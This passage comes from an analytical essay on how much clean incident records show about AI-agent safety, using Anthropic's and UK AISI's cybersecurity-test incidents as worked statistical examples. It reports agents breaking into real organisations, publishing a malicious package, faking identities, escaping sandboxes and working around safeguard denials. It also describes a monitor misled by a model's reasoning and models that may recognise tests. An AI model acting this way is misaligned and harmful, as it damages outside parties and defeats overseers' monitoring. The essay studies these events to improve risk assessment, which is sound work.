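The best-known criticism of this kind of reasoning followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, describes how NASA had dealt with earlier damage to the seals.

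On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the seals without destroying them. Officials took each safe return as a reason to accept the same risk on the next flight. In one case the gas had eroded a third of the way into a seal. Tests had shown that a seal would fail only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials called this a safety factor of three.

Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. If engineers design a beam to carry a load without cracking, and the load cracks it a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The engineers don't understand why the crack stopped where it did, so they can't assume that the next one will stop in the same place.

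The flight record could not settle the matter either. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Before the Challenger disaster, 24 missions had flown without such a loss. The chance of 24 safe missions is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 and nearly 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. It could rule out only loss rates above about 12%. The damaged seals were much better evidence because they showed that the design was not working as intended.

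The same argument applies to OpenAI's package server in early July. Agents took control of the server, which the sandbox was designed to prevent. The lack of known damage outside the company did not show how much protection remained. An analyst using the precursor method from nuclear safety would have marked that barrier as failed and asked how likely the others were to hold.

### When a near miss reassures and when it alarms

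Experiments by Dillon and Tinsley suggest why people reason as NASA's managers did. In one, described in the electronic companion to their 2008 paper, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. This design separates the risk people feel from the risk they can calculate, so it tests the researchers' argument that near misses make people feel safer.

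Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested the idea on the general public and professional risk experts. Participants chose how much flood insurance to buy and whether to leave home before a hurricane. Newswise reports that among both the public and the experts, those who had earlier escaped harm by chance bought less insurance, or none, and were less willing to leave.

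The details of a near miss can reverse its effect on people's caution. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared people who had no information about earlier storms, people who read about a harmless near miss, and people who read about a near miss with obvious harm. Reading about the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves than those in the other two groups. It also made them more optimistic, which explained part of the difference, but didn't change their general willingness to take risks.

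*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found a similar pattern in decisions about evacuating a household, taking a Caribbean cruise and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels more than how probable people think it is (*Close encounters*). If so, telling decision-makers the correct probability may not be enough to make them careful.

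Luck can have a similar effect even when people can see it is luck. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* describes experiments in which participants predicted coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The payment rose from 25 cents for a bet on "at least zero" to \$8 for all five. With a fair coin, "at least three" always has the highest average payout, \$1. Yet people who had guessed well at first went on to make riskier bets.

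Other findings are mixed. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an experiment in which near-losses changed supply and demand when people had to anticipate what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued the insurance. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of attitudes to injury on farms, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more careful and some that found the opposite. Much of the work by Dillon and her colleagues also relies on hypothetical scenarios, which differ from the decisions an on-call engineer makes about a live alert.

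OpenAI's two decisions fit the pattern. The run continued after the scan on 27 June, which had no visible consequences. Responders took the server offline within a day of the outage on 4 July, which did visible damage. But an outage forces a response anyway, and nobody has published what the staff were thinking, so the psychology is only a possible explanation.

### Would the warnings have stood out at the time?

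*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Investigators who search the two months of records before a breach will find warnings, but they would probably find odd behaviour before any other date too. According to AIHA's guide to near misses, most people see them as false alarms until something bad happens. They are often right, because nothing bad follows many warnings. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

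The Hugging Face case shows that warnings came before one breach. An operator deciding whether to stop a run needs to know how often such a warning leads to a breach, which is its *predictive value*:

$$P(\text{breach}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{\text{warnings followed by a breach}}{\text{all warnings of that kind}}.$$

The case adds one to the numerator of this fraction, but the denominator, the number of similar alerts, is unknown. The predictive value would be about 10% if OpenAI's staff had dealt with ten similar alerts that year, and about 0.01% if they had dealt with 10,000.

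A low predictive value doesn't by itself justify letting a run continue. Suppose one alert in 200 precedes a breach. Staff who always let the run continue will be right 199 times out of 200, but stopping is still the better policy if it would prevent the breach and a breach does more than 200 times as much harm as a pause. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and stop all training of the research model and its derivatives, and that doesn't include any harm to others. Pausing one test on 27 June would have been much less disruptive. If only one alert in 10,000 preceded a breach, the case for always stopping would be much weaker.

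OpenAI's new rule makes stopping close to the default. Responders have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that a severe alert is a false positive, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule they would probably have paused the run on 27 June, because they had confirmed that the agents were moving through the network.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The same objection about hindsight applies, since OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised on ordinary runs.

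The failed attempt on 8 May looks important mainly because of what followed, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for not acting on it. Hindsight matters less for the decision to resume tests on 7 July, because responders already knew that agents had taken over a server that was supposed to contain them. Even without knowing anything about Hugging Face, they could tell that containment had failed at least once.

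To estimate how often such failures lead to worse ones, investigators would have to search whole collections of runs, including the many in which nothing happened, and report how many runs they searched. Anthropic attempted such a count in its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

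## What can be concluded from Anthropic's count of incidents in its test runs?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

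The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and took data from its production database. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. If a severe failure is defined as unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, all three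 incidents were severe.

### One in 47,002

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 1 in 47,002. The Poisson model gives a 95% interval around it. The lower end is the expected count at which three or more incidents would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the expected count at which three or fewer would. Those counts are 0.619 and 8.767, so the interval runs from

$$\frac{0.619}{141{,}006}\approx\frac{1}{228{,}000}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{8.767}{141{,}006}\approx\frac{1}{16{,}000}.$$

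An operator whose agent runs on Claude can't conclude from this count that the agent will break into a stranger's systems at most once in 16,000 sessions. The interval accounts for chance in the count, but it depends on three false assumptions: that the runs were independent, that a break-in was possible in all of them, and that they resemble the operator's sessions. A larger sample wouldn't correct these assumptions.

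### One fault behind every incident

All the incidents arose in environments built by one partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. The four Opus 4.7 runs also shared the same model, exercise and unlucky company name. Some of them may even have reached the same system, because during one attack the model found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there.

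If the shared fault makes the three incidents one event, the 95% interval is about 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000. The upper end is about 220 times the lower end, compared with 14 times for three separate incidents. Even this interval uses the wrong unit, because a fault like this arises once per environment or partner, however many runs follow. Suppose Anthropic had five testing partners and one of them had left a connection open. The 95% interval for the share of partners with such a fault would be 0.5% to 72%, and another 100,000 runs with the same five partners would do little to narrow it.

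The same fault also affected other companies' tests. CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests included unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies' own disclosures named GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Claude models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that these later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic had already made public and are not materially separate incidents. Adding up the laboratories' announcements will therefore count one fault several times. Irregular also argues that the incidents show little about any particular model, because the real company's site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. This is a fair point about the models' hacking skill, but it doesn't explain why some runs attacked the site and most did not.

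### Runs in which nothing could go wrong

A model in a properly sealed environment can't break into a real company by way of an open connection, however recklessly it behaves. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which the connection was actually open. Anthropic's 141,006 is the number in which it *could* have been, and Anthropic has not published the smaller figure. The rate depends heavily on it:

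| Runs with an open connection | Rate of runs with a break-in (six runs) |
|---|---|
| 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,667 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 167 |
| 100 | 1 in 17 |

Irregular uses a different denominator and puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". It doesn't say how many simulations there were or how many had an open connection, so we can't tell from its figure which row is closest to the truth.

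The number of runs is also a poor measure of exposure when runs differ so much in length, and hours or actions would be better. The runs with break-ins involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Irregular notes that the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a simulation. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent its first 1,800 or so actions on the intended target before it found the real company. If the test had stopped after 1,000 actions, the run would have counted as clean. Similarly, an operator whose agent used to work for ten minutes at a time has little evidence of how it would behave on tasks that take a day.

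Opus 4.7 and the internal model looked elsewhere only after the intended route had failed. Opus 4.7 hadn't found the flag, and the internal model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The most relevant runs may therefore be those with both an open connection and a task the model can't finish, which would be fewer than all runs with an open connection.

The denominator can also grow, as it did when Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents in total. That is a rate of 1 in 120 million, which makes the models look over 2,500 times safer than the July figure did, although nothing about them had changed. Most of the added transcripts came from work that had little chance of producing such an incident.

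### Without the usual barriers

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The count is therefore weak evidence about containment in ordinary use, where those safeguards are in place.

Anthropic ran several safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents to estimate how much difference they would have made, and reported the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The filters that block cyberattacks in released models would have stopped all three almost at once, because the instructions openly asked for an attack. The automated check in Claude Code would have stopped two. It would have denied 66% of the Mythos 5 actions and 55% of the Opus 4.7 actions, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked so much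 like a normal exercise.

These results are encouraging about cases where a user asks an agent to hack something. They are weaker evidence about cases where an agent oversteps during an innocent task, because a filter would have no attack request to react to. Two successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. A replay can't fully show what a model would have done after a block. In a few trials, Mythos 5 often tried to work around the denials, though only in simple ways.

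One barrier remained, which was the agent's own restraint. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped attacking it. In September, the researchers restarted that model from the same point many times and let it take up to ten further actions each time. It backed off in 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions carried a new 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the same tendency to carry on persisted throughout a run, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. An operator who had recorded the original run as proof of good restraint would have been relying on an unusual outcome.

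Ordinary use also often lacks the sealed environment that most of the tests had, because many agents have internet access by design. The rate in general use could be lower than 1 in 47,002 because of the safeguards, or higher because of the internet access.

### From 1 in 47,002 to four in five

Anthropic tested how the models behave once the conditions for an incident are present by building simulated capture-the-flag tasks that had no solution within the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulated the surrounding environment, including a realistic but fake internet. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The rates were lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

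The rate for Mythos 5 is about 39,000 times the naive one. Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{conditions arise})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{conditions}).$$

The replication estimates only how often an agent does harm under these conditions. The July count also depends on how often the conditions arise, and it combines several models. An agent that did harm in 82% of runs under these conditions would still have an overall rate of 1 in 47,002 if the conditions arose once in about 38,500 runs.

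An operator doesn't know how often the conditions arise. For the newer model with a rate of 31%, if one session in 10,000 combines an impossible task with a way to go out of bounds, the expected number of severely harmful actions in a million sessions is 31, before accounting for other safeguards. If only one session in a million does, the expected number is 0.3. The operator could estimate this frequency from ordinary logs by counting tasks that the agent couldn't finish and checking what it was able to reach at the time. That would be much quicker than waiting for severe failures.

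Anthropic warns against taking the 82% and the 31% at face value. The auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how common such situations are in real use. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. This was correct, so a model might do harm in a simulation and still behave well when the people and systems are real.

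AISI, which ran its own simulations, is less inclined to excuse a model on these grounds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation while attacking real systems. A model's claim that its targets are simulated is therefore a poor guide to whether it would act differently if they were real. The exact percentages, however, apply only to the simulation in which they were measured.

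### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI's tests avoid one of the main problems with Anthropic's count, because every run had an open connection. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8% (ordinary 95% interval about 4 to 15%).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. Its rate was 21%, with an interval of about 10 to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. The five other models never overstepped, but they had only 44 runs combined. Even if all five had the same rate, it could be as high as 6.6%, so the record can't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

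The intervals are too narrow because agents could reuse what earlier ones had left behind. UK AISI describes the 19 unsanctioned actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them part of one agent's sustained activity. In some runs, configuration errors led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. These errors explain only part of the result, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

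It would be wrong to set the 21% directly against 1 in 47,002 and conclude that AISI's tests were 10,000 times as dangerous. AISI counted actions against outsiders whether or not they succeeded, and the most serious ones failed. Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The fairer comparison is between settings for one model:

| Setting | Share of Mythos 5 runs | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tasks | 82% | A severely harmful action |
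| Anthropic's simulated coding tasks that require leaving a sandbox | 59% | An attempt to get out |
| UK AISI's tests on the real internet | 21% | An unsanctioned action against outsiders |
| Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack | 0% | An attack on the simulated Hugging Face |

The different criteria can't account for the whole spread. In the last scenario, every released model that Anthropic tested attacked in 0% of runs, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38%. Mythos 5 has no single rate of exceeding its limits, so an operator who quotes a rate should name the setting in the same sentence.

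### Failures that nobody noticed

On 22 July, the day before the review began, Anthropic knew of no break-ins in its tests. Applying the rule of three to the same 141,006 runs would have given an upper bound of 3 in 141,006, or 1 in 47,002. Two days later, Anthropic had counted three incidents, so the observed rate was also 1 in 47,002. The figures match by coincidence, because the rule also divides three by the number of runs, but the match shows how weak the clean record was as evidence. Hardly anyone was looking for break-ins, so the record would have been just as clean if there had been 30.

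Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the fact. Irregular hadn't noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. Irregular points out that log monitoring is unusually hard in this setting because a model in a hacking test constantly produces suspicious activity.

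The rule of three can allow for missed failures. Let $p$ be the chance that a session fails severely and $d$ the detection probability. If each failure has the same independent chance of detection, a session adds a failure to the log with probability $pd$. After $n$ sessions with an empty log, the rule of three therefore limits $pd$, not $p$, to $3/n$, and so

$$p\le\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

For the operator with 10,000 clean sessions, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 if the log records half of all severe failures, and to 30 in 10,000 if it records a tenth. As $d$ approaches zero, the bound passes 100%, and the record no longer rules out any failure rate.

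The operator can measure $d$ by planting failures. If the log catches 20 out of 20 realistic ones, $d$ is at least 86% with 95% confidence. The bound then becomes 3.5 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. Planting 20 failures takes far less effort than running thousands more sessions, and without this test the operator has no good grounds for setting $d$ to 1.

The formula can still mislead if whole groups of sessions are missing from the log. Suppose a tenth of the operator's sessions run on a server that the log doesn't cover. If failures were spread evenly across sessions, $d$ would be 90% and the bound 3.3 in 10,000. But the log would still be empty if all 1,000 sessions on that server had failed.

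Anthropic's first search had a similar problem. The company had many transcripts to review and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs, and the oldest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

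### Counting what two searches missed

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched the 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search was much more thorough than the first, and it makes a large number of similar break-ins less likely. How much less likely depends on $d$, the probability that the search detects a given incident. The search found all four known incidents, which gives a lower 95% limit of only 47% for $d$, since $0.47^4\approx0.05$. With a detection probability of 47%, a search would on average find four incidents out of about eight.

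*Capture-recapture* is a standard way to estimate how many cases two searches have both missed. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch $n_1$ fish, mark them and put them back, then catch $n_2$ and see that $m$ of these carry a mark. If the second catch is independent of the first, it should contain the same share of the marked fish as of all the fish:

$$\frac{m}{n_1}=\frac{n_2}{N},\qquad N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

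Anthropic's July search found three incidents, the later scan found four, and three appear in both. The estimated total is $3\times4/3=4$, which would mean no incidents are left to find. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero, which is absurd with so few cases.

The method fails here because the second search was not independent of the first. Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it designed the scan, and is unlikely to have accepted a scan that missed them. Both searches also relied on signs of internet access in the transcripts, so an incident without recognisable signs would have been hard for either to find.

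Suppose, for example, that there were really ten incidents. The first search finds the three most conspicuous, and the second finds those three again, because they are conspicuous, but only one of the other seven. The two searches would then report three incidents and four, with three in common, as Anthropic's did. The estimate would still be four, and six incidents would remain undiscovered. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the estimate would be the same if the searches had found every incident.

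Two searches could also be misled by the same explanation if both use AI reviewers that read the explanations of the model under review. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

A search by different people, looking for different signs, would provide better evidence than a third scan of the same kind. Outside records, such as network providers' logs or complaints from affected companies, would help most because gaps in Anthropic's transcripts wouldn't affect them. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for its investigation, which brings in different people but still starts from the company's own records.

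### Records that survive

A record can also mislead through *survivorship bias*, which arises when failures remove cases from view and people draw conclusions from those that remain. If 100 operators each run an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing severely in any session, about 37 of them will have clean records after 10,000 sessions each. If the others withdraw their agents and only the 37 publish, a reader will see 370,000 sessions without a severe failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 123,000, which is about one-twelfth of the true rate.

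Each of the 37 records may be complete and accurate, but pooling them without the other 63 is a mistake. To avoid it, the reader needs a list of operators drawn up before anyone knew the results, so that withdrawn agents are still counted.

An extreme version of this problem concerns catastrophes that would leave nobody to look back. Philosophers call it the *anthropic shadow*, after the Greek word for human being, not the company. Anyone who looks back will find no such catastrophe in their past, whether the danger was large or small. Some conclude that this clean record is no evidence of safety.

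Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe over a century was either 1% or 50%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Anyone observing at the end of the century is certain to find that it passed safely, so on this argument the odds stay even. Critics answer that survival was not certain at the start of the century, when the chance of surviving was 99% in one case and 50% in the other. Someone who survives should therefore raise the probability that the risk was 1% from 50% to about 66%. Similarly, a person who pulls the trigger of a revolver and hears a click has some reason to think it was empty, even though they would not have lived to hear a shot.

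The critics' argument is stronger when the observers existed before the danger and could have stated their expectations in advance. The question is harder for events in the distant past, such as asteroid strikes that might have prevented humans from evolving, because nobody was there to expect anything. The answer then depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers still dispute.

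The anthropic shadow is the bias that arises because people can't record a disaster that would have killed them. It doesn't weaken the incident counts from OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI, because none of those incidents threatened the people who counted them. It matters only for claims about a failure that would end all record-keeping. Even if critics of the anthropic shadow are right, having survived so far is no stronger evidence of safety than any other failure-free record of the same length.

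## Does a record still count after the model or its use changes?

The operator with 10,000 clean sessions now wants to replace the model behind the agent with a newer one. Strictly speaking, the clean sessions are evidence only about the old combination of model, tools, permissions, tasks and safeguards, because each of these affects how often the agent leaves its bounds or how often something stops it. As Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict, because small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. The old record is still relevant, but somewhat less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

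Readers can't judge a record's relevance unless they know what it covers. After Anthropic reported its 141,006 test runs, a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which period, models and types of test the runs came from.

### What a change can break

Suppose sessions fall into several types, where type $i$ makes up a share $t_i$ of the work and fails severely with probability $q_i$. The overall failure rate is

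$$p=\sum_i t_i q_i.$$

If 95% of the old sessions were routine tasks that fail once in a million, and 5% were hard tasks that fail once in 5,000, the overall failure rate was about 1 in 91,000. If the operator now gives the agent hard tasks half the time, the rate rises to about 1 in 10,000, even though the agent and its safeguards have not changed. This rise would have been hard to predict from the old record, because only about 500 of the 10,000 sessions involved hard tasks, which puts the upper bound for hard tasks alone at 1 in 167.

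Ordinary users bring a mixture of tasks, so $p$ is an average. An attacker looks for the task type with the highest $q_i$ and repeats it, which turns the average into a maximum. A disguised instruction that gets past every barrier might turn up by accident once in 100,000 sessions, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. When the operator blocks it, the attacker will look for another. Sessions from before anyone tried to attack the agent are therefore weak evidence about what happens once attacks begin.

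Wider access makes new kinds of failure possible. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete data by accident, so ten thousand read-only sessions can't rule out any rate of accidental deletion once the agent has permission to write.

A new model can change every $q_i$ at once. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tasks, two newer models did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5, which shows how much models from the same company can differ in the same setting. People may also rely more on a better model. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, and also more capable and used more autonomously than any earlier model. Such a model could fail less often on each task and still have more severe failures overall.

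### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

A test session counts as exposure only if the agent behaves as it would in real use. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of its test sessions as tests and never oversteps in those. Of 10,000 clean test sessions, only 100 then provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 3 in 10,000. If $r$ is the share of test sessions the agent recognises, the rule of three becomes

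$$p\le\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

This resembles the correction for missed failures, but $r$ is harder to measure than the detection probability because an agent's written reasoning may not mention that it suspects a test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. If better training is the reason, the improvement should carry over to real use, but it may not if the newer models were just better at recognising a test. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is similarly hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, which are tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

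Evaluators can get some evidence by changing how realistic a test looks. Anthropic edited the transcript of a Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A belief that nothing was real therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. The same method could be used to check good behaviour. If a model stays within its bounds no matter how few signs of a test remain, its clean test sessions deserve more weight.

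### Discounting old sessions

A simple way to use an old record after a change is to count each old session as a fraction $w$ of a new one:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=w\,n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the operator's new model has completed 1,000 clean sessions and the operator gives the old ones a weight of 0.3. The 10,000 old sessions count as 3,000, the total is 4,000, and the upper bound is 3 in 4,000, or 1 in 1,333. Before the change it was 1 in 3,333. Other weights give very different results:

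| Weight of each old session | Effective sessions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
| 0.3 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 8,000 | 1 in 2,667 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 1 in 3,667 |

How much weight to give the old record is a judgement that can't be derived from the record itself. Clean old sessions followed by clean new ones are compatible with every row of the table. Contained incidents help a little because they are more frequent. The old model had 20 in 10,000 sessions, so the operator would expect about two in the first 1,000 sessions of a new model that behaves the same way. Ten would be strong evidence of a change for the worse. Zero would be unsurprising, because it would happen 14% of the time without any change.

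Discounting also removes the 95% guarantee. Suppose the new model fails severely once in 1,000 sessions on average. It still has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 without a severe failure, and the operator would then report an upper bound of 1 in 1,333, which is below the true rate. The bound would be wrong 37% of the time instead of at most 5%. Anyone who publishes a discounted bound should also publish the weight and the undiscounted figure for the new sessions.

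Frequent upgrades put a ceiling on how much evidence a record can accumulate. Suppose the operator runs 10,000 sessions a quarter, changes the model every quarter, and each time multiplies the weight of everything older by 0.3. The effective exposure then approaches

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-0.3}\approx 14{,}300$$

sessions and never exceeds it, so even after ten clean years the upper bound would be no lower than about 1 in 4,800.

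### The proven-in-use argument

Engineers call an argument *proven in use* when it supports a system with evidence of good operation elsewhere or in an earlier version. Salako and colleagues put it into mathematical form. Let $X_A$ be the unknown failure probability in the old situation and $X_B$ the one in the new situation. An assessor links them with a claim that the new situation is no worse, held with some confidence $\phi$:

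$$P(X_B\le X_A)=\phi.$$

The assessor then combines this with other defensible beliefs and the clean runs from both situations, and uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst conclusion that fits. The hard part is to justify $\phi$. Salako and colleagues go through several possible grounds, each of which leaves some doubt:

| Why the new situation may be no worse | Why the assessor can't be certain |
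|---|---|
| Developers built the new system to the same specification with better methods | It may be a poor result of a good process, or the old one a lucky result of a worse process |
| Engineers removed known defects | Fixes sometimes introduce new defects |
| Engineers added an independent safety monitor | In rare cases, added safety equipment makes a system less safe |
| The old sessions were a stress test with more difficult cases | The testers may have misjudged which cases are difficult |

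The case for counting the old record is unusually strong when the only change is an added monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, because every case that defeats the new system would also have defeated the old one. Replacing the model is more like building a new system with better methods, where the assessor knows what such methods usually produce but not whether this system is typical. The assessor's doubt about the new model should then reflect how often similar changes have made things worse. An operator who has replaced the model ten times without a deterioration can only rule out, at 95% confidence, a deterioration rate above 26% per replacement.

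Salako and colleagues also found that similar-sounding beliefs can support quite different conclusions. As a simplified example, suppose every model is either good, with one severe failure in a million sessions, or bad, with one in 1,000. An assessor initially gives the old model only a 20% chance of being good, and is 95% sure that the new model is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 5% is all probability that the old model is good and the new one is bad.

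After 10,000 clean sessions, the old model is almost certainly good. The 5 percentage points of doubt were out of 100 and are now out of the remaining 20, so the probability that the new model is bad has risen to 25%. The better the old model turns out to be, the harder it is for the new one to be no worse. If the assessor had instead been 95% sure that the new model is no worse *whatever the old model's failure rate*, the probability that the new model is bad would be 5%. The first belief implies about 250 severe failures in the next million sessions, and the second about 50. An operator who says only "we are 95% confident that the upgrade is no worse" could mean either.

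The old record is useful even under the less favourable belief. If the new model completes 3,000 clean sessions, the probability that it is bad falls from 25% to 1.6%. Without the old sessions, that probability could still be as high as 22% after the same 3,000.

### A log that outlasts a change

An operator who keeps a detailed log can give different parts of the record different weights. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs without enough detail can mislead even cautious assessors. They describe how a self-driving car's log could record the software version and driving conditions each time its safety monitor makes a decision. An assessor can then select a narrow slice, such as version 5.2 at junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A decision made at just over 15 metres per second belongs to a different slice.

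An agent's log could record each session's model version, tools, permissions, task type and active safeguards. If the operator later extends the agent's access to email, sessions without email access don't count toward the exposure for email failures, but they still count for other failures. Narrower groups contain fewer sessions, so the bounds will be higher, but it will be clearer what they apply to.

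An incident record is hard to use when deciding whether to remove a safeguard, because the safeguard affected what happened. If a car's monitor brakes and no crash follows, the log doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without braking. Engineers have to simulate that case, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the simulation. An operator who wants to remove a network filter after a year without incidents likewise doesn't know which of the blocked actions would have caused a severe failure. The operator could replay them in a sealed environment with the filter off.

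### Expanding in stages

In confidence bootstrapping, the scheme for deploying self-driving cars in stages, each safe period justifies only a limited further period. Under the flat prior, the chance that the next $m$ sessions are all clean after $N$ clean ones is $N/(N+m)$. An operator who wants this chance to be at least 90% can run up to $N/9$ more sessions, which is 1,111 after 10,000 clean ones.

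At this pace it takes 44 stages to reach a total of a million sessions. The chance of completing all of them without a severe failure is still only about 1%, the same as for running them in one go, because the intermediate totals cancel:

$$\frac{N_0}{N_1}\times\frac{N_1}{N_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{N_{k-1}}{N_k}=\frac{N_0}{N_k}.$$

Stages limit the damage without making the agent any safer. The operator can stop after the first severe failure instead of discovering a hundred at the end of the year, but only if they find that failure before starting the next stage. The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months, in which time an operator would have been able to approve several further stages.

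The scheme also has to account for upgrades. If an operator changes the model after 100,000 clean sessions, giving those sessions a weight of 0.3 reduces the effective record to 30,000 and the next stage from about 11,000 sessions to 3,300.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

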